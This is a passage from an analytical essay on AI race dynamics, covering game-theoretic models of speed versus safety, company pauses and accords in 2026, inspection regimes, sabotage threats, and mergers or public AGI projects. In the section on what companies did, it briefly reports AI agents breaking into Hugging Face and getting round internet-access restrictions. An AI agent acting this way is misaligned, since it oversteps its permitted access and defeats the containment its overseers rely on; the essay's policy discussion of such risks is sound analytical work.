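Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder. A company can see its rivals' released models but not the better ones they may be using internally. If each model stays secret for L months, a firm that breaks the agreement can race for L months before anyone responds, gaining a lead of (1 − g)L months. For example, if safety advances half as fast as AI can and models stay secret for six months, the firm is three months ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't win back those three months. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if secrecy is brief enough.

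This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing a rival's capability usually makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that older model choose their precautions once and can use the information only to judge how hard they need to compete, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to punish cheating. Evaluators who work inside the companies and can report on unreleased models would therefore let each company know whether the others were keeping their word, in addition to looking for unsafe systems.

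### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards weren't good enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Labs behave roughly this way in models of AI races, where they are willing to be careful if their lead is large enough, but rarely are when the race is close.

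OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After another agent got round restrictions on its internet access in September, the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a much broader pause, covering training, testing and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Both pauses followed accidents, and a company that stops to repair its containment may not be willing to slow down when nothing has gone wrong.

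In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to deliberately slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. They also cite a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

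On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of AI development.

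Gan argues that audits won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. They could still lead to more safety work. If every lab in his model devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the labs also respond by raising the share they devote to capability from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from serving customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

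Anthropic went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what the company was already doing. It had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no accident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

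Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research to make the next one more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days whenever capabilities jump. The wait is meant to keep people involved in the work and give them time to study each model before it is used to build its successor.

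A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Companies could still race to reach such a limit, but a follower could catch up with a leader that had to stop there. The limit would also require an agreed way to measure how much smarter than people an AI is, which may be harder than counting the days of a waiting period.

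*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". It is substantial compared with typical leads, since the top AI model usually stays on top for about seven weeks. Anthropic may be giving up nearly a whole turn in the lead, although smaller research projects will make up some of the time. The effect on safety is probably much smaller. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 per cent to about 74 per cent if one lab arrives six weeks later, and to about 72 per cent if all three do. This comparison is very rough, because his model starts at a later stage of AI development than today's.

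The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both companies went on selling more advanced systems after September, and that Anthropic had released two new ones earlier in November. Google was at least as active. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that two months of public support for a slower pace hadn't produced anything like a common pause. They came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they aren't evidence of how Google responded to it.

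### Whether a legal limit would favour large firms or China

Amodei concluded that voluntary steps weren't enough and that only a law could make every company comply. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that such rules favour large firms and help China.

The first objection is partly right. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made much the same argument in response to Amodei's second essay, saying that large developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules and keeping others out. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't have to follow them. But a start-up that wanted to catch up with the leaders would have to, and the cost might stop it.

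In Gan's model, the race is safer with fewer competitors. The risk is 53 per cent when two labs race and 75 per cent when three do. But keeping several companies in business helps prevent the leaders of any one of them from gaining power over the state. A law that shut out newcomers might therefore make an accident less likely but a seizure of power more likely.

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but didn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. Rules on appeals and a short list of permitted reasons for stopping a project would help, though officials could still make wrong decisions while following the rules.

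The objection about China is harder to dismiss. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that keeps racing whatever the leader does. Two kinds of domestic rule, a monthly ceiling on risk and a lag on the models used for research, then make the leader's own AI safer but raise the risk to the world. The lag seems very similar to Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader down mostly towards the end, when the follower can catch up and its system is very capable but less safe.

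But the same paper suggests that a short delay wouldn't let China overtake. The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, even if having less to copy didn't slow the Chinese companies at all. But a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

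### Inspecting chips and data centres

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, describes one such agreement. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in the audited ones.

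Gan asks how long two countries would stick to a pause if either could leave. Inspections have to be good enough that secret research isn't worthwhile, but they can't cost more than either country gains from the agreement. In his example, both conditions hold for just under 19 months.

The agreement weakens because both countries keep acquiring chips even while they comply with it. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret research to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years it would need less than six. Once that time falls below about seven months, the burden of inspections that could detect cheating early enough outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

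| | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |

Plan A needs 60 months. Several improvements together might be enough, and limiting the supply of new chips would address the cause directly. The example depends on assumed costs and benefits, so its exact dates mean little, but the reason for the decline is sound. An agreement also becomes harder when the countries are more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

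The main weakness of inspections is that they can reveal too much. Earlier research found that arms control agreements are rare partly because the openness needed to check them can endanger a country's security. Gan doesn't discuss this risk. An inspector who can tell that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how permitted models work, or where to aim a missile strike on the site. Chips that enforce the rules by themselves would reveal less, but they are probably years from general use.

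Inspections are easier among companies in one country, since the government can send inspectors. The companies might have trouble arranging this without the government. An agreement between competitors on how fast to do research could break competition law, even if its purpose has nothing to do with prices.

### Promises with conditions

A company that would lose too much by slowing down alone can promise to slow down if its rivals do. If they refuse, it loses nothing by having made the promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can maintain restraint if each keeps pace with safety for as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. This works in the middle range of danger, provided each firm can promptly see what the other is doing.

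Racing forever as a punishment would endanger everybody, including the firm that imposes it, and one false report of cheating could set it off. A milder threat, such as racing until the cheater has lost its advantage, would be safer but might deter less. Getting five companies to make the promise is also harder than getting two, since a single refusal could release all the others from it.

The condition can also concern the AI itself. The think tank IFP proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be severely dangerous, and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move people and computing power from that research to safety or useful applications. Companies that doubt the danger can accept such a rule more easily, because they expect never to reach the threshold.

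But someone has to measure whether a company has met the condition in its promise, and the company knows far more about its own research than outsiders do. The company may also change the promise when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February. So a conditional promise is much stronger if someone else holds the company to it.

OpenAI's old promise, to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, was also conditional. Such a promise could be very valuable near the end of a race. In the earlier break-even example, the total risk after a year's delay was 45 per cent. If the dangerous rival stepped aside and nobody else was close, the total risk would be only 10 per cent.

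But the leader can use the extra time only if it knows beforehand that the rival will step aside. OpenAI's promise never guaranteed that, so a leader would be foolish to plan a year's delay around it. The promise would be more useful if several companies made it, named an outside judge and agreed on the evidence the judge would need.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats. In it, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang predict that a country will try to stop a rival that seems about to gain control of the world through AI. It might begin by secretly hacking the rival's project to spoil a training run, and as a last resort it could attack power plants or data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much reason to race to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement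 "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat to sabotage a rival's training runs doesn't depend on a treaty or on trust. It could also support a treaty, because a country that caught the other cheating could do more than resume racing. Secretly ruining a training run is also much less drastic than a nuclear strike, which makes the threat easier to believe.

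The main weakness of threatening a rival's AI project is that a government has to judge how close the rival is to superintelligence, and satellites can't show how capable an AI is. The government could wait until the threat no longer works, or act too early and risk starting a war over a system that was never going to be a superintelligence. It also has less time to make this judgment as computing power grows.

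Threats of sabotage also don't slow a race between companies in the same country. The American government won't sabotage OpenAI to reassure Anthropic, and it doesn't need to, because it can pass a law.

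## Whether one public project would end the race

A government could also end a race at home by merging the leading companies into one public project. Or it could leave them alone and start a careful project to compete with them. Whether either would make a catastrophe less likely depends partly on how firms behave when they have fewer rivals.

### How firms divide their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part on speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

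An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Each of *n* equal firms spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the losers, while a catastrophe costs every firm 1. If the other firms' shares add up to Y, and the squares of those shares add up to Z, a firm can expect

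(x(1 − x) − x² − Z) / (x + Y)

The term x(1 − x) covers the cases where the firm wins safely. The terms x² and Z cover catastrophes caused by its own AGI and by other firms' AGI. Each firm chooses the *x* that gives it the highest payoff, and because the firms are all alike, they all end up at

x = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Expected payoff to each firm |
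|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | almost 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose and more to gain by raising its own chance and lowering theirs. The example overstates the case for monopoly because a lone firm in it loses nothing by waiting. A real monopolist would want its revenue soon and would ignore most of the harm to outsiders.

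With four firms, each has an expected payoff of −0.09 from racing, but they still race. A firm that quit would still suffer any catastrophe the other three caused, and its expected payoff would fall to −0.25. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size in their own model, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they competed, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's "suicide region" rests on the same logic.

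The critical size also determines whether better-funded firms are safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe in an industry below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but they raise it in a larger industry. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A cap on computing power, which many people favour, could raise the risk in an industry with few firms. The critical size depends on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, so nobody can say with much confidence whether today's industry is above or below it.

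New firms may also bring their own resources. Gan assumes this in his model of AI labs, and in one version each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. In that version, labs may devote a smaller share of their computing power to capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates as the number of labs increases from one to five, because there are more dangerous systems.

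Merging firms does less good if each can already see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing AI for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, both will stop no earlier than a monopolist would, but no later than a firm that wrongly believed its rival had already stopped. In several versions of the model, these two stopping times are close together, so a merger would gain little. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, however, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. A merger is then much more valuable, though inspectors who told each firm sooner might achieve the same thing.

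Competition can make firms launch AI too late as well as too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may delay its launch to learn from a rival's experience with a new AI, but that firms using similar technology are more likely to launch too early. Today's leading companies build broadly similar systems, so premature launches are probably the bigger worry.

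### A careful public competitor

A firm can sometimes make a race safer by committing to go slower. In the example with three firms, suppose one commits to spending only 20 per cent of its resources on speed. The other two each cut their share from 25 to 24 per cent, the risk of catastrophe falls to 23 per cent, and all three firms are better off.

If the firm committed to 10 per cent instead, the others would go down to 22 per cent and the total risk would fall to 20 per cent. But the slow firm would win less than a fifth of the time and would be worse off than before. Its shareholders probably wouldn't accept that. A government might, if it cared more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

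Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a cautious public project can improve matters "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, this is because the project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more careful. The table below uses the invented example to help show which environments these are. Except where stated, the public project has the same resources as one firm and spends 10 per cent of them on speed.

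| Competitors | Share that private firms spend on speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 25% | 25% |
| Three firms and a public project | 25% | 24% |
| Three firms and a public project that spends 30% on speed | 28% | 28% |
| Three firms and a public project with five times a firm's resources | 26% | 20% |
| Three firms and a public project that shares its gains | 23% | 22% |
| Two firms and a public project that replaces the third | 22% | 20% |
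| A public project alone | – | 10% |

A public project does more good by taking over a racing firm than by joining the race. If it races against three firms, they don't slow down, and it wins only 12 per cent of the time. Giving it five times a firm's resources raises its chance of winning to 39 per cent. With a tenth of a firm's resources, it would leave the total risk almost unchanged, at 24.9 per cent. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar public project, but a small country would struggle to spend enough to influence the leading companies.

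The public project must also be much more careful than the firms. A project that joined the race and spent 20 per cent on speed would leave the total risk at about 25 per cent, even though its own system would be safer than theirs. The firms would respond to the extra competition by spending slightly more on speed, which would cancel the benefit.

Private firms become more careful if they have less to lose from the public project winning. The row about shared gains assumes that a safe public AGI would be worth half as much to each firm as winning. In the example, firms slow down if it would be worth more than a ninth as much as winning. A government could give firms a share of the gains by offering them licences to use the public AGI or shares in its revenue.

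All these benefits depend on the government keeping its project slow while it is behind in the race. That would be hard to defend to the voters who had paid for it, particularly if a foreign rival were also ahead. A project the government set up to be careful could then become the hurried one in the table.

### One Western project or several

Merging the companies would avoid that temptation at home. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) compares a single Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and security.

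A merger would remove the contest between Western companies, though teams inside the new project might still compete with each other. The merger would help less if regulation could make several companies more careful without merging them. Competing companies also look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A monopoly would have less reason to do any of this.

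A single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It could keep its best systems for itself, because it would have no competitor to lose customers to. It would also probably work more closely with the government. The president could supervise one project much more closely than five. All this would make it easier for insiders to seize power.

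The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by banning the project from lobbying and from buying media companies. But a public project would sell access because of a policy that officials can reverse, whereas a company has to sell its products to avoid bankruptcy.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government help. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. If it grew bigger than all the separate companies combined, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than they had. The government could instead require strong security at several companies. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to keep AI away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal from a well-defended project and would have a stronger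 motive to try.

Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They haven't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became powerful enough to do so.

Supporters of a merger can point to the unilateralist's curse, since every extra project is another chance to make a fatal mistake. Rules that only slow the race don't solve this problem, because each project can still decide on its own that it is ready to launch. A rule requiring outside approval before a launch would address the problem better.

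A merged project might also be badly managed and bureaucratic, and different teams could no longer try whatever they liked. This could slow progress, which is a serious objection for someone who wants America to win but may be one of the best arguments for a merger for someone who mainly fears misalignment.

Hadshar and Davidson think it fairly feasible to regulate a race between Western companies. This has since come to look harder, because the accord that the leading American companies had signed by late 2026 was voluntary and had no speed limit. The realistic alternative to a merger may therefore be a race with weak rules. But a government that can't agree on a speed limit will probably also struggle to agree on a takeover with strong protections against abuse.

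A narrower merger might avoid some of the danger. Only one public project would be allowed to carry out the largest training runs, and the law would forbid it to sell anything. Private companies would adapt its models and compete for customers. This would prevent a race to train ever larger models without giving one seller control of the whole market. But the project would still have each new model before anyone else did, and a few months of sole access to a superintelligence might be enough for someone to seize power illegitimately.

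Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power seems the strongest consideration here. Companies racing each other can be dangerous, but they also watch each other, and a government that merges them can't easily recreate independent competitors later.

### How a merger at home could speed up rivals abroad

Even a merger that ended the race at home could make the race with China worse. The effect depends on how much faster the merged project would go, and on how China would respond.

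Pooling computing power would give the project a head start. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. Suppose three equal labs that would each take 18 months to get through the takeoff period alone combine their chips and keep using the same share for research. Gan's equations imply that they would finish in about 12.5 months. The project could use the 5.5 months gained for safety work and still finish within the original 18 months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the merger disrupts nothing.

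Forethought calls this a paradox, since speeding up American development could reduce racing by giving America more time to pause later. But China could merge its own companies too. If it had four equal labs with the same starting point, merging them would cut their 18 months to about 11. The country with the more divided industry has more to gain from a merger, and an authoritarian government might also complete one faster.

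A merger sends foreign governments a clearer signal than a company's product launch. They can believe that OpenAI wants customers, but they will find that hard to believe of a project that answers to the president. China might also try to slow the project down. Forethought mentions the possibility of a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off many of the project's chips.

If the government justifies the merger as a way to beat China, officials will find it harder to pause at the most dangerous moment, even with a comfortable lead. Pausing would be easier if Congress had created the project to prevent accidents.

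The earlier break-even example roughly shows how large a foreign reaction would cancel the benefit. With the dangerous rival, the total risk after a six-month delay was 31 per cent. Suppose a merger at home lowers the careful project's own risk from 15 to 10 per cent.

| Foreign rival's chance of launching first after the merger | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 15% | 21% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 38% |

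The merger does more harm than good if it raises the foreign rival's chance from the original 25 per cent to more than about 30 per cent. That isn't a large increase, and Forethought guesses that a merger probably would intensify the race with China. If the rival were less dangerous, the merger could still do more good than harm with a larger increase.

### Who controls the system and who is left out

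A merger under full state control is only one way for governments to get involved. They could also buy shares in the companies, use their power as customers, or build AGI together with other governments.

| Design | Who decides whether to launch | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The government | Foreign governments and any private developers that the law shuts out |
| Public stake | Company managers, unless the public shares carry special rights | Foreign governments, and rival companies in which the state owns nothing |
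| Public buyer or funder | Company managers, though the government can refuse to pay | Companies without contracts, and foreign governments |
| International project | The members, according to their voting rules | Countries that don't join |

Full nationalization ends the domestic race, as long as the government also stops anyone from starting a new AI company. It gives the government the best chance of enforcing a pause. But it also lets people who may command the army decide whether to launch an advanced AI, and foreign governments have only that government's assurances to rely on.

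The argument for public ownership is strongest where a company's interests differ most from everybody else's. In the earlier example, shareholders had a financial reason not to fund a $5 billion safety measure that was well worth it for the world. A government whose citizens would suffer a quarter of the damage should value the same measure at $25 billion, so it would have good reason to pay for it. Many supporters would add that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* quotes Aschenbrenner, who calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

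Opponents of public ownership reply that governments also have their own interests, such as winning the next election or intimidating a rival state. Officials may protect a favoured company from competitors, or keep funding a failing project to avoid embarrassment. Citizens harmed by a private company can ask the state for protection, but they have fewer ways to seek help if the state caused the harm.

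A public stake in a company is a milder measure, and its effect depends on the rights that come with it. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. The Chinese state probably gained more influence over ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, when a state-backed investor bought only 1 per cent of it but received the right to appoint a director.

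Owning a stake in a company can also make a government less willing to regulate it. Suppose the government owns 10 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, and a six-month pause would reduce the company's value by a fifth. Ordering the pause would cost the Treasury $20 billion. That is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but the loss would appear in the accounts immediately, while nobody could prove that the pause had prevented anything. If the government owned shares in only one company, it would also have a reason to be harder on that company's competitors. Equal stakes in all the companies would remove this favouritism and reduce the public's interest in which one won, but each company's managers would still want to win.

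In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes developing AGI in one or more companies with shareholders from many countries. The host government would set rules for responsible development, and there would be protections against the seizure of investors' property. Foreign shareholders would have less to fear from the company's success because they would get part of the profit. This would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. But dividends don't protect a country from an army equipped with superintelligence, and foreign investors would have to trust the host government not to take over the company when it became most valuable.

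A government can change what AI companies compete for by buying from them, while leaving them in private hands. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri recommend using public procurement this way in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. A government could refuse to buy any system without a convincing safety case, which would make precautions more profitable. It could also divide its orders so that firms would lose less by coming second. In the example with three firms, suppose the winner of a safe race gets 60 per cent of the prize and the others get 20 per cent each. The firms then spend 14 per cent on speed instead of 25, and the risk of catastrophe falls by the same amount.

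This is a surprisingly large effect for a measure that requires no takeover. But the measure works only if government orders make up a large part of what the companies hope to win. A company that expects to earn trillions from private customers may not care much about losing a federal contract. A government that is afraid of China may also buy the most capable system even if a slower one is safer. A foreign competitor gets no share of the orders, so its reasons to race stay the same.

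An international project could include some foreign competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the advantages, disadvantages and most desirable form of such a project. In a podcast about this work, Forethought compares a project led by the United Nations with ones run by a single government, private companies or a coalition. The podcast also discusses an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a scientific experiment. The model's membership and voting rules might make a US-led coalition workable.

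Intelsat began in 1964 as a mostly Western consortium for communications satellites. Members invested in the system and voted in proportion to their shares, which let the United States lead without owning everything. For AGI, the voting rules would matter a lot. If America had 40 per cent of the votes and a launch needed two-thirds, America could block a launch but couldn't approve one alone. This would be a real check on the American president, though he could still override it by sending soldiers to a data centre on American soil.

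The Soviet Union didn't join Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. The two satellite networks could coexist without endangering anybody, but two AGI projects might not be able to. A coalition of democracies that excluded China would end racing among its members but leave out the competitor they worry about most. Including China would address that, but the members would then have to either share their research with a government that several of them regard as an enemy or agree to build a powerful system whose workings most of them couldn't inspect.

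Those left out of any of these designs would have good reason to worry. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. If so, voting rules written for a technical project would govern people who never agreed to them. If the jump in capability were smaller, existing governments would remain in place and membership in the project would matter much less.

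### How far governments have gone

None of the four designs exists yet for AGI. In the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the government is a partner and customer, but the companies still own their models and decide what to train. The June 2026 proposals for the government to buy stakes in AI companies would go further, though a minority stake wouldn't normally let the government stop a launch. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". A powerful official could more easily coordinate the government's dealings with the companies, but the companies would still be separate.

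China mixes state influence with private competition. The state can put a director on the board of an important company, as it did at ByteDance, and direct officials and funding towards the technologies it wants. But companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai still develop competing models, and Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign of a government project to reach superintelligence first. An American merger would therefore probably come before a Chinese one. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to copy it, without knowing if the US government intended its project to slow down or to win.
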